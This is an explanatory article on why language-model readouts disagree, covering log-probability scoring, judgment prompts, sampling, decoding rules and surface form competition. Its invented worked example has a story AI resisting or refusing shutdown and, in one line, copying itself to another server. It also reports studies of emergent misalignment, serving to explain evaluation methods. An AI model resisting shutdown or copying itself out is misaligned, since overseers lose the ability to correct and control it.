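# Disagreement between what language models score as likely and what they generate or assert

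## Three ways to read what a language model prefers

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Researchers often want to know other things about a model, such as whether it has learned the grammar of a language, whether it favors a true claim over a false one, or whether it tends to continue a story about a machine by having the machine obey or resist. To find out, they need a readout, a procedure that turns the model's probabilities or outputs into a claim about what it prefers, knows or tends to do. Here, "prefers" means only that the model gives something more probability or writes it more often, and implies nothing about wants. Researchers mostly use three readouts. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to prepared texts, ask the model a question, or let the model write and count what it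 produces. The three often give different answers, even for the same model and question.

### From the next token to a whole text

Language models work on tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write that after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a good model should put much of its probability on "blue", "green" or "clear" and very little on "refrigerator". The softmax still gives every token, including "refrigerator", a probability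 above zero.

The probability of a longer text follows by the chain rule. Take the probability of the first token, multiply it by the probability of the second given the first, multiply that by the probability of the third given the first two, and go on to the end. The product shrinks fast. In a set of lecture slides by Jurafsky, a very simple model that looks only one word back gives "I want english food" a probability of 0.000031, and that sentence needs only five factors, one for each word and one for the sentence ending there. A text of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has probability 10 to the power of −500, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Researchers therefore work with log-probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens:

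log P(text | context) = log P(token 1 | context) + log P(token 2 | context, token 1) + …

For the 500-token text, the sum is about −1,151, which a computer handles easily. Taking logarithms leaves the order unchanged, so the more probable of two texts has the higher log-probability, the one closer to zero. A difference between two log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio between the probabilities. With natural logarithms, a difference of 0.69 means that one text is twice as probable as the other.

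These numbers measure how typical a text is. Aboulalaâ stresses that a highly probable text is not necessarily correct, and that an ungrammatical sentence has a small but nonzero probability. Aboulalaâ also objects to the common phrase that a model predicts "the next best word". The model supplies a whole distribution, and a separate decoding rule picks a word from it. Greedy choice, for instance, takes the most probable token at every step, while plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it.

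### Direct scoring, judgment prompts and sampled generation

In direct scoring, the researcher supplies the texts instead of having the model generate them. The researcher gives the model a context and a candidate continuation, adds up the log-probabilities of the continuation's tokens, does the same for a rival continuation, and compares the totals. The comparison is cleanest for a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the feature under test. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the example of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". These sentences have the same length and nearly the same words, so a difference in their probabilities most likely reflects the verb.

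A judgment prompt asks the model to judge a statement or to choose between options. Linguists often call it a metalinguistic prompt, because it requires a judgment about language. Hu and Levy show that such a prompt can closely resemble direct scoring and still differ from it. To score directly, a researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Alternatively, the researcher can quote the same words in a prompt that asks which word is most likely to come next, and again compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The second method changes the text before the comparison, and a model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text. A model that carried out the task perfectly would give the same distribution both times, but a real model might not.

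Judgment prompts come in several forms. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, distinguishes the yes/no form, which asks whether a single sentence is acceptable, from the forced choice, which asks which of two sentences is better. A lettered multiple-choice question is a forced choice with more options. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the answers can affect the result when the model sees them together in a lettered list, but not when each answer is given to the model and scored separately.

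In sampled generation, the researcher draws many continuations from the model, sorts them by what they express, and reports how often each kind appears. Results can depend on the sampling settings. To estimate a model's expected performance, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, sample from the full distribution at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and excludes no unlikely tokens. Aboulalaâ likewise recommends plain sampling for studying the model's distribution itself, since other decoding rules alter it before drawing.

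Sampling has two drawbacks that direct scoring avoids. A person or, often, another language model has to judge what each text means. Sampling also tends to miss rare behavior. If a model writes something once in ten thousand continuations, a researcher who draws a thousand has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, whereas direct scoring can immediately give the probability of a particular wording.

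### Base models and post-trained models

Developers first train a model solely to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Most then train it further to follow instructions or behave as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models on about 550 billion tokens of mostly general text, then on 2.15 million example conversations, and then on 270,000 pairs of responses, with the better response in each pair marked. Only the later stages teach a model to treat a question as something to answer. A base model may follow a question with an answer, but it may equally follow it with more questions, as in an exam paper.

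Base models still have tendencies. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona. To measure that distribution in base models, researchers usually choose scoring, partly because it does not depend on following instructions. Qian and colleagues note that a base model can have difficulty inferring the intended task from a short prompt, so evaluators often put a few solved examples before the question. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such evaluations, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) add that choosing a letter from a list is an unnatural task for a system that only predicts text. They trace the habit of scoring each answer separately to the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-3, which did much better that way. They also observe that open-ended tasks tend to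 give less useful signals for small base models and early in training.

The kind of model often determines the kind of readout. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than a hundred languages, scores prepared answers for base models and samples written answers from models with instruction training. The choice can also depend on access. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses scoring for models with public weights and generated text for commercial models, whose owners do not expose the probabilities. Both choices are sensible, but anyone who compares a base model's scored result with a post-trained model's written one has changed both the model and the readout, and cannot tell which change caused the difference in results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) avoids this problem by giving both kinds of model the same unfinished sentences and analyzing what they write.

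### A worked example

Suppose a base model receives the text "The engineer said the AI would be shut down. The AI" and assigns the following probabilities to the next word. In this invented example, each word counts as one token.

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| agreed | 0.10 |
| objected | 0.08 |
| resisted | 0.07 |
| declined | 0.06 |
| refused | 0.05 |
| protested | 0.04 |
| words that settle nothing yet ("was", "had", "then" and so on), each below 0.10 | 0.60 in total |

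A researcher who uses direct scoring compares an obvious pair of words, "agreed" and "refused", and finds probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 (log-probabilities of −2.30 and −3.00). The model favors agreeing by two to one. Replacing "refused" with "objected", which has a probability of 0.08, would narrow the margin, but no single word for refusal would reverse it.

A second researcher runs the model a hundred times with greedy decoding and gets "agreed" every time. The model appears firmly disposed to accept shutdown.

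A third way is to draw a thousand continuations at temperature 1. About 100 begin with "agreed" and about 300 with one of the five words for refusal, so refusal is about three times as common as agreement. The other 600 or so can't be classified from the first word and need to be continued further. Some of the first 400 may also need to be reclassified, since a story can begin "The AI agreed" and go on to describe the AI copying itself to another server.

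A fourth researcher adds a question after the story, asking whether the AI would agree to the shutdown, and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table doesn't determine the result, because the question creates a new context with its own distribution. The answer may reflect how often "yes" follows questions of that form in the training text as much as anything about the story. If the question were worded "Would you agree to be shut down?", it would no longer be about the same character.

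None of the four made an arithmetic error. The first three could report opposite conclusions from the same list of numbers, so the disagreement needs another explanation.

### What "disagreement" covers

In the example, the readouts measure different quantities. Direct scoring compared one wording of refusal with one wording of agreement, while sampling estimated the total for all the wordings. The probability of refusal was spread over five words, and the probability of agreement was all on one. The five refusal probabilities sum to 0.30, against 0.10 for "agreed", which is the same 3-to-1 ratio that sampling found. The two readouts are seldom this easy to reconcile for longer texts, because nobody can list every way to express a refusal. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, study models that turn broadly harmful after training on narrow material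 such as bad medical advice. They score prepared responses and also sample responses from the models, and they warn that the score does not directly estimate how often the models generate harmful text.

Judgment prompts are harder to reconcile with the other two, because summing string probabilities does not give the model's distribution over judgments. Pasternak suggests that string probabilities test something like production and judgment prompts something like comprehension, so a full picture needs both. This is an interpretation of accuracy scores that would also fit other readings. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all", also concludes that the two methods capture substantially different aspects of a model's behavior. But a weak correlation between two methods is poor evidence for this on its own,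 because it would also appear if one of them were noisy.

Separately, a method can distort the quantity it is meant to measure. In a forced choice, a model may favor whichever option comes first. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) notes that accuracy then measures the strength of that habit instead of knowledge of grammar, and its remedy is to present every pair in both orders. In direct scoring, every additional token lowers a text's log-probability, so the raw sum can favor short answers, and evaluators usually correct for length. In sampled generation, the judge can distort the results. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the judge's alignment scores fell on only about ten distinct values, so a misalignment rate based on a cutoff mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. The usual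 check is to vary something that should not matter, such as the order of the options, and see whether the result changes.

It is not always possible to tell which of these has happened. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two defensible setups and got largely reversed orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (−1 would be a complete reversal). One setup scored each answer's full text and the other had the model choose a letter, which suggests that they measured different quantities. But the setups also differed in the length correction, the metric and how they combined the tasks, and any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal.

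The remaining possibility is that the model really is inconsistent. Imagine a model that continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" nine times in ten, but answers "no" nine times in ten when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. This doesn't violate the laws of probability, since the two distributions are conditioned on different contexts. The statements conflict, but calling this an inconsistency in the model assumes that both outputs express a view about the same fact. Variation in outputs is not enough to show inconsistency. The model in the shutdown example sometimes writes agreement and more often refusal, but these are different possible stories and don't contradict each other. Before claiming real inconsistency, a researcher has to rule out that the readouts measured different quantities, and then that option order, answer length or a coarse judge distorted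 one of them.

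## Why the most probable text differs from what a model usually writes

The five wordings of refusal only partly explain why greedy decoding and plain sampling gave opposite results in the shutdown example. The other reason is that the mode of a long random process, its single most probable outcome, almost never happens. This is true even of a run of coin flips, so it doesn't depend on wording.

### A hundred flips of a weighted coin

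If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 flips (the mode) is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. That sequence has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is 11 million times smaller. Yet 100 flips will usually give roughly 60 heads and almost certainly won't give 100. This is because only one sequence is all heads, while about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together these account for about 8% of the probability. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads account for about 97%.

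Someone who had to bet on one exact sequence should still bet on 100 heads. Aboulalaâ similarly argues that choosing the mode is the best policy when only an exact match earns credit. That is an odd standard for text, where many different wordings are usually acceptable.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use the same coin to introduce the typical set. The definition needs two quantities. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely outcomes have high surprisal. Entropy, written H, is the average surprisal over everything that could happen. With logarithms to base 2, heads has a surprisal of 0.74 bits, tails has 1.32 bits, and the coin's entropy is 0.97 bits per flip. The typical set contains every sequence y of length T whose average surprisal per symbol lies within some small margin ε of the entropy:

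| −(1/T) log₂ p(y) − H | < ε

For 100 flips and a margin of 0.06 bits, these are the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. The all-heads sequence is not among them because its average surprisal, 0.74 bits per flip, is far too low.

The asymptotic equipartition property is the theorem that makes this set useful. As a sequence Y₁, …, Y_T drawn at random from the process gets longer, its average surprisal settles at the entropy:

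−(1/T) log₂ p(Y₁, …, Y_T) → H

More exactly, the chance of a gap larger than any fixed margin shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer. For a coin, this follows from the law of large numbers, because the log-probability of a sequence is a sum with one term per flip, and the average of many independent terms approaches its expected value. For long sequences, the typical set therefore holds nearly all the probability and has roughly 2 to the power of T × H members. For the 100 flips, that is about 2⁹⁷ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

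"Equipartition" means that the typical sequences share the probability about equally, but their individual probabilities can still differ greatly. A sequence with 70 heads is about 3,300 times as probable as one with 50, though both are in the typical set. They are about equal only in average surprisal per flip, which is the quantity the theorem concerns.

The effect appears even in short sequences. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and is flipped 20 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 0.08%, while the sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of over 53%.

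### What carries over to language models

The theorem allows each symbol to depend on earlier ones, as words do, but it requires a fixed length T and a process that is stationary and ergodic. In a stationary process, the probability of the next symbol depends on the preceding symbols and not on the position in the sequence. In an ergodic process, a single long sample is enough to learn all the statistical properties of the whole.

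Language models break these conditions. Most have a special token that ends the text, and nothing can follow it, which rules out ergodicity. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister and colleagues) gets around this by treating the model as a process that keeps producing tokens after the end token. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) takes the stricter position that most neural language models are neither stationary nor ergodic, so an entropy rate is not guaranteed to exist, and without one the typical set is undefined.

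Suppose a model's first token determines, with equal probability, whether it writes a memorized counting rhyme or an endless list of random digits. Each digit has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, and each word of the rhyme has almost none. The entropy over the whole process is about 1.66 bits per token, but every text the model writes has an average surprisal per token far below or far above that.

Differences in length are another reason the most probable text can be unlike what a model usually writes. Suppose that at every step a model ends the text with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes one of ten words, each with probability 0.09. The empty text has probability 0.1, any particular one-word text 0.009, and any particular two-word text 0.00081. The empty text is therefore the most probable, although the model writes at least one word 90% of the time and nine words on average. Meister and colleagues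 cite experiments with real translation systems in which the most probable output was usually empty.

Researchers have proposed two weaker substitutes for the theorem. In the *probability-quality* paper, Meister and colleagues cap the length of the texts, which makes the model's total entropy finite, and estimate that entropy by averaging the surprisal of 100 sampled texts for each prompt. This gives a reference point for any model but doesn't guarantee that texts cluster around it, as the rhyme and digits examples show.

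Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a result that does not assume stationarity. At each step of a text, the model's distribution over next tokens has an entropy. For a long sampled text, the average surprisal per token approaches the average of those entropies along that text. The rhyme would have a reference level near zero and the digit list one of 3.32 bits, so each text matches its own level. But because different texts can have different levels, the theorem no longer implies that they are roughly equal in probability. It also concerns texts that can grow without limit, so it does not account for the end token.

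The same paper tests Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* had an average next-token entropy of only 0.11 bits, a sign that the model had memorized it, and its surprisal was several standard deviations lower still. The excerpt was therefore more predictable than text the model would generate itself. Yet the model would be very unlikely to write it out in full. Mudireddy and colleagues point out that, with about a 99% chance of matching the book at each token, a random sample should depart from it after only about 100 tokens. An article from *Harper's Magazine* had the opposite result, with a surprisal several standard deviations above the reference level. The prepared texts that researchers score may therefore be much more or much less predictable than anything the model usually writes.

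Typical here means typical of the model, which may differ from what is typical of people. Ahmed and Singh use a bound from earlier work to argue that even a model with a small error per token can have a very different entropy from real language over long texts. The bound is an upper limit on this difference, and it grows with length until it excludes nothing, so it doesn't establish that trained models have a large mismatch.

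Despite these complications, the most probable text still differs from ordinary samples, and showing this takes very little theory. Even if the most probable 500-token text had a probability of 0.9 at every step, its total probability would be about 1.3 × 10⁻²³. Plain sampling usually produces the most probable text only when the model is nearly certain throughout, as it may be for a one-word answer to an easy question.

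### Decoding rules

The decoding rule determines whether a researcher sees the most probable text, a typical text or something else. Most rules change the next-token distribution at each step and then sample from the result.

Temperature sampling raises every token's probability to the power of 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which favors the more probable tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p, so the number it keeps depends on how concentrated the probabilities are. Aboulalaâ notes that a fixed k keeps implausible tokens when a few words hold most of the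 probability and can discard reasonable ones when it is spread over many.

Meister and colleagues propose locally typical sampling, which applies the idea of typicality to one token at a time. It ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy of the next-token distribution and keeps the closest ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold.

The table applies these rules to an invented distribution over the word after "The lake was".

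| Decoding rule | calm | cold | deep | gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Locally typical, threshold 0.4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

Locally typical sampling with this threshold removes the most probable word, "calm", because its surprisal of 1 bit is further from the distribution's entropy of 1.68 bits than the surprisal of "cold" or "deep" is. Three of the rules allow more than one word but never produce "gone" at the end of a sentence about a lake. If a researcher samples with any of them and reports that the model never writes "gone", that result comes from the rule. The count would still be zero if the model's probability for the word were a thousand times smaller.

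Beam search looks for a probable whole text by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam width, extending each by every possible token, and keeping only the most probable results. With a width of one, it is greedy decoding. If the beam is wide enough that nothing is discarded, it finds the most probable text up to the chosen length. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, note that the software they used also corrects for length, and a search with that correction is no longer a search for the most probable text. Another method is to draw many samples and return the most probable one, which gets closer to the most probable text overall as the number of samples grows.

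A further option is to sharpen the distribution over whole texts. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete text to a power α greater than one and divides by a single constant Z so that the results add up to one:

p_α(text) = p(text)^α / Z

It resembles temperature sampling with α = 1/τ, and people easily take the two for the same operation. They can push in opposite directions.

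### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

Consider a model that writes texts of two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are five possible second tokens, each with probability 0.2. After B there are two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

Greedy decoding picks A, since 0.6 is greater than 0.4, and then has to choose among five equally likely continuations. Any of them gives a text with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The most probable text is B followed by its likelier continuation, with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search with a width of two finds it because it keeps both A and B as candidates when it considers the second token.

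To sharpen with an exponent of two, temperature sampling squares the probabilities one token at a time. For the first token, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete text. The five A texts get 0.0144 each, for a total of 0.072, and the two B texts get 0.1296 and 0.0016. After rescaling, A's share is about 0.35.

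| Text | Plain sampling | Squaring each token's probability | Squaring each text's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then any of its five continuations | 0.60 in total | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| B, then its likelier continuation (the mode) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| B, then its less likely continuation | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Lowering the temperature has made the mode rarer and the output slightly less probable on average. The mean log-probability of a text, measured under the original model with natural logarithms, falls from −1.77 to −1.79. Sampling from the power distribution instead raises it to −1.43. Zenn and Geiping prove that raising α can never lower this average, but they can give no such guarantee for rules that work token by token.

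Their proof that the two operations differ comes down to the rescaling. Temperature sampling rescales at every step, so it divides a text's sharpened probability by a constant for each token, and each constant depends on what came before:

p(text)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

The power distribution divides every text by the same Z. Token-by-token sampling divides by a constant at each step, so the two agree only if the product of those constants is the same for every text. In the example, the constant for the first step is 0.52 whichever token comes first. The constant for the second step is 0.2 after A (five times 0.04) and 0.82 after B (0.81 plus 0.01), so token-by-token sampling inflates the A texts about four times as much as the B texts. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the discrepancy. As the temperature approaches zero, token-by-token sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always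 starts with A, while the power distribution concentrates on the most probable text.

To sharpen whole texts correctly, a sampler has to weight each first token by what can follow it. The weight is 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072 for A and 0.16 × 0.82 = 0.131 for B, so A's share is 0.35. For a real text, this means summing over every possible continuation, which nobody can do exactly. Zenn and Geiping credit Karan and Du (2025) with the first method for sampling from a language model's power distribution. Later methods approximate the sum by generating trial continuations, or run many candidate texts in parallel and repeatedly reweight them.

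### The odds between two texts

In the example, the same model begins 100% of its texts with A under greedy decoding, 69% at temperature 0.5, 60% under plain sampling, 35% under the power distribution with α = 2, and none under beam search with a width of two. The phrase "the model's output" therefore has no definite meaning without a specified decoding rule.

Comparing the scores of two texts does not specify a decoding rule. The mode has probability 0.36 and each A text has 0.12, so plain sampling produces the mode three times as often as any one A text. The ratio is about 2.2 to one at temperature 0.5 and nine to one under the power distribution, while greedy decoding never produces the mode. As in the shutdown example, these odds cover only the two texts being compared, and most texts still begin with A under plain sampling.

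The text people see in a finished product often comes from a different distribution than the one direct scoring measures, even when the underlying model is the same. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to a temperature of 1, but the companies do not disclose the settings behind their chat products. DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6, which its web interface uses, and a top-p threshold of 0.95. At a temperature of 0.6, the sampler raises every next-token probability to the power of about 1.67 before it draws a token.

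## How wording and frequency enter a string's probability

Direct scoring gives the odds between two exact strings. A string's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message and on how likely they are to choose that wording for it. For a string with a single meaning, the two factors multiply:

P(string) = P(message) × P(wording | message)

A low score can come from either factor, and the total doesn't show which. Word frequency can affect both. "Cordelia went to the store" is less probable than "He went to the store" because people seldom write about anyone called Cordelia. "Whirlpool bath" is less probable than "bathtub" partly because people seldom use that term even when they mean something to bathe in.

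### Messages and errors

Linguists have to separate these factors from a third, whether the sentence is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from a simple account of how text comes about. A writer picks a message m and then either follows the grammar (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string is a sum over all the ways it could have arisen:

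P(string) = Σ P(string | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical string, that errors are rare, and that an error usually gives a string close to the correct one. If ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors a writer could make, then approximately:

P(grammatical string) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(string with one error) ≈ (ε / K) × P(m)

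Suppose ε is 0.01 and K is 10. The grammatical sentence in a minimal pair is then 990 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. This ratio is the same whether the message's probability is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁵, because P(m) appears in both lines and cancels.

The message's probability doesn't cancel between unrelated sentences. With the same numbers, a faulty sentence with a message of probability 10⁻⁹ is about a thousand times as probable as a correct sentence with a message of probability 10⁻¹⁵. Even sentences that differ by one letter can have different messages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the faulty "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge". The faulty sentence is most plausibly a slip for "The moon emerges", and people write about one moon far more often than about several.

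### Three predictions and 280,000 sentence pairs

Hu and colleagues draw three predictions from this account and test them on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, using two base models for each language. The English models are GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3 70B.

Hu and colleagues predicted that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be correlated, since both contain the message term, and that the correlation would be weaker the more the sentences differed in meaning. They found both effects in both languages. The result fits the theory but is not a strict test of it, because the two sentences in a pair also share most of their words. A model that represented only which words are common, and not messages, would produce some of the same correlation.

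Human ratings provide a harder test. If the message cancels, the gap in log-probability between the two sentences should reflect how bad the error is, as should the gap in people's acceptability ratings. The two gaps did correlate, both for English examples from linguistics articles and for Chinese examples from a syntax textbook. Hu and colleagues also expected a weaker correlation for pairs less alike in meaning. They found this in English but not clearly in Chinese, where they had only 213 pairs.

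The remaining prediction concerns pooled sentences. Evelina Leivada and colleagues had argued that if probability reveals grammatical knowledge, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The theory gives no reason to expect such a threshold, because messages vary so much in probability. Length is another reason not to expect one, since grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and so any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero is more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones.

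Hu and colleagues measured separation by the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. None of the five scores they tested exceeded 0.75, although the models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of matched pairs. The theory predicts only that separation may be poor, so good separation would not have refuted it. But the result undercuts the inference that models lack grammatical knowledge because no threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

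### Pairs that differ in what they say

Tests of dispositions use pairs of another kind. "The AI agreed" and "The AI refused" are both grammatical, and they differ in message by design. The message term is what the researcher wants to measure, so it should not cancel. The trouble is that the wording term doesn't cancel either:

log-probability gap = gap between the messages + gap between the wordings

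In the shutdown example, the refusal message is three times as probable as the agreement message. But "agreed" gets all of its message's probability, while "refused" gets only a sixth. The string "agreed" is therefore twice as probable as "refused" (6 ÷ 3 = 2), which matches the direct scoring result.

The theory of Hu and colleagues does not help here because it treats the choice between equivalent wordings as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. This simplification does little harm when comparing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, since both reflect the same choice, but a study of dispositions has to separate the message from its wording.

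### Surface form competition

Strings for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", take probability from each other because a model's probabilities add up to one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Their main example is a multiple-choice question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "Whirlpool bath", which is correct, and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which are good answers but not options, and leave "Whirlpool bath" with very little.

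The effect can change an answer. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", it gives "Canada" the higher probability. More generally, Holtzman and colleagues point out that plain scoring favors answers with few paraphrases.

Their remedy is to compare each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral phrase from the same kind of task:

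score(answer) = log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral phrase) ]

Domain-conditional pointwise mutual information divides an answer's probability after the prompt by its probability after a neutral phrase. For the prompt "The bar closed because", the neutral phrase is "because". GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", but "it was 3 AM" scores higher after the division.

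Holtzman and colleagues tested the method on 16 sets of questions with four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3. Depending on the model, it had the best or tied-best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length, the usual alternative, gave 43.8% on OpenBookQA and 57.4% on CommonsenseQA. The correction lowered accuracy on some sets, including the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, where accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%.

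These gains don't show that competition was the cause. To test that, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions, so that the model scored one fixed sentence ("the bar closed") after each possible cause. With only one string to score, no wordings compete. All the scoring methods then necessarily gave identical results, because the correction divides both options by the same number. The informative comparison is therefore how plain scoring did on the reversed questions and on the originals. It was more accurate on the reversed questions for four of the eight models, less accurate for three and unchanged for one. For the largest GPT-3, its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the correction had reached 89.2% on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain scoring does worse. Their figures allow for a large contribution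 from something else, although the reversed questions read less naturally, which may have lowered the scores.

The correction also measures something other than the probability of a meaning. Splitting each probability into message and wording gives:

P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral phrase) = [ P(message | question) / P(message | neutral phrase) ] × [ P(wording | message, question) / P(wording | message, neutral phrase) ]

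If the wording accounts for the same share of its message's probability in both contexts, the second bracket equals one and the rarity of the wording cancels out. The method assumes this, which is often reasonable. But the first bracket measures how much the question raised the message's probability, which can differ greatly from how probable the message is given the question.

Suppose "agreed" has probability 0.08 after a neutral phrase and 0.10 after the shutdown story, while "exploded" goes from 0.0001 to 0.001. The corrected score favors "exploded" by eight to one, although the model writes "agreed" a hundred times as often. This may be acceptable in a quiz, where the right answer should be the one the question makes more likely. It is a poor estimate of what a model tends to write. (Researchers use a related frequency correction when they compare the answers a model generates with the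 ones it accepts.)

### When competition cannot change the answer

Accuracy can rise for many reasons, so a gain in accuracy doesn't measure competition. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, supplied a definition that doesn't depend on accuracy. For each option, take all the strings that mean the same thing, including the option itself, and add up their probabilities. Competition is the amount by which these totals exceed the probabilities of the listed options:

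competition = Σ over options [ P(all wordings of the option) − P(the option as listed) ]

Nobody can list every wording, so this quantity is out of reach. But all the unlisted wordings lie outside the options, so competition can be no larger than the probability that the options leave over. In the worst case, all of that leftover probability belongs to the runner-up. Competition therefore cannot change which option wins if:

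1 − P(all listed options together) < P(top option) − P(second option)

If two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, the gap between them is 0.30 and the leftover probability is 0.10, so the condition holds. Even if all the leftover probability belonged to paraphrases of the second option, that option's total would be only 0.40, still below 0.60.

Now suppose two options have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05. The leftover probability is 0.85, far more than the gap of 0.05, so the condition fails, and the second option's total could in principle be as high as 0.90. Competition might reverse the result, but not necessarily, because most of the 0.85 could belong to irrelevant text, or the top option could have just as many paraphrases as the second. In the shutdown example, where "agreed" and "refused" have these probabilities, the other words for refusal were enough to reverse the order.

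Wiegreffe and colleagues tested how often the condition held for six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained only the question, it almost never held for base models. For the largest GPT-3 base model, it held on 0.5% of questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and on 4.6% when the prompt included eight solved examples. When the prompt also listed the options with letters and the model had only to supply a letter, it held on 98.4% with eight examples. Listing the options nearly eliminates competition because the model no longer has to predict the answer's wording.

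Higher probability on the answer options did not consistently bring higher accuracy. Two of the three base models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3, were most accurate when given the question alone, which put the least probability on the options. For the GPT-3 model, the rank correlation between probability on the options and accuracy on MMLU was −0.84. For FLAN-T5, which is instruction-tuned, it was 1.00, although two of the three question sets were in its training data.

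The probability a model gives to the answer options mostly reflects whether it has picked up the format. Listing the options without the question raised their combined probability on MMLU from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that probability by only about 3 more points, but it raised accuracy by about 12. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the options and using a mutual-information correction for base models, and listing the options without the correction for instruction-tuned models.

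The bound therefore gives no protection in the usual setting for scoring base models' dispositions. A researcher could make it hold by listing the possible endings before the story, but the task would then be a multiple-choice test instead of a story continuation.

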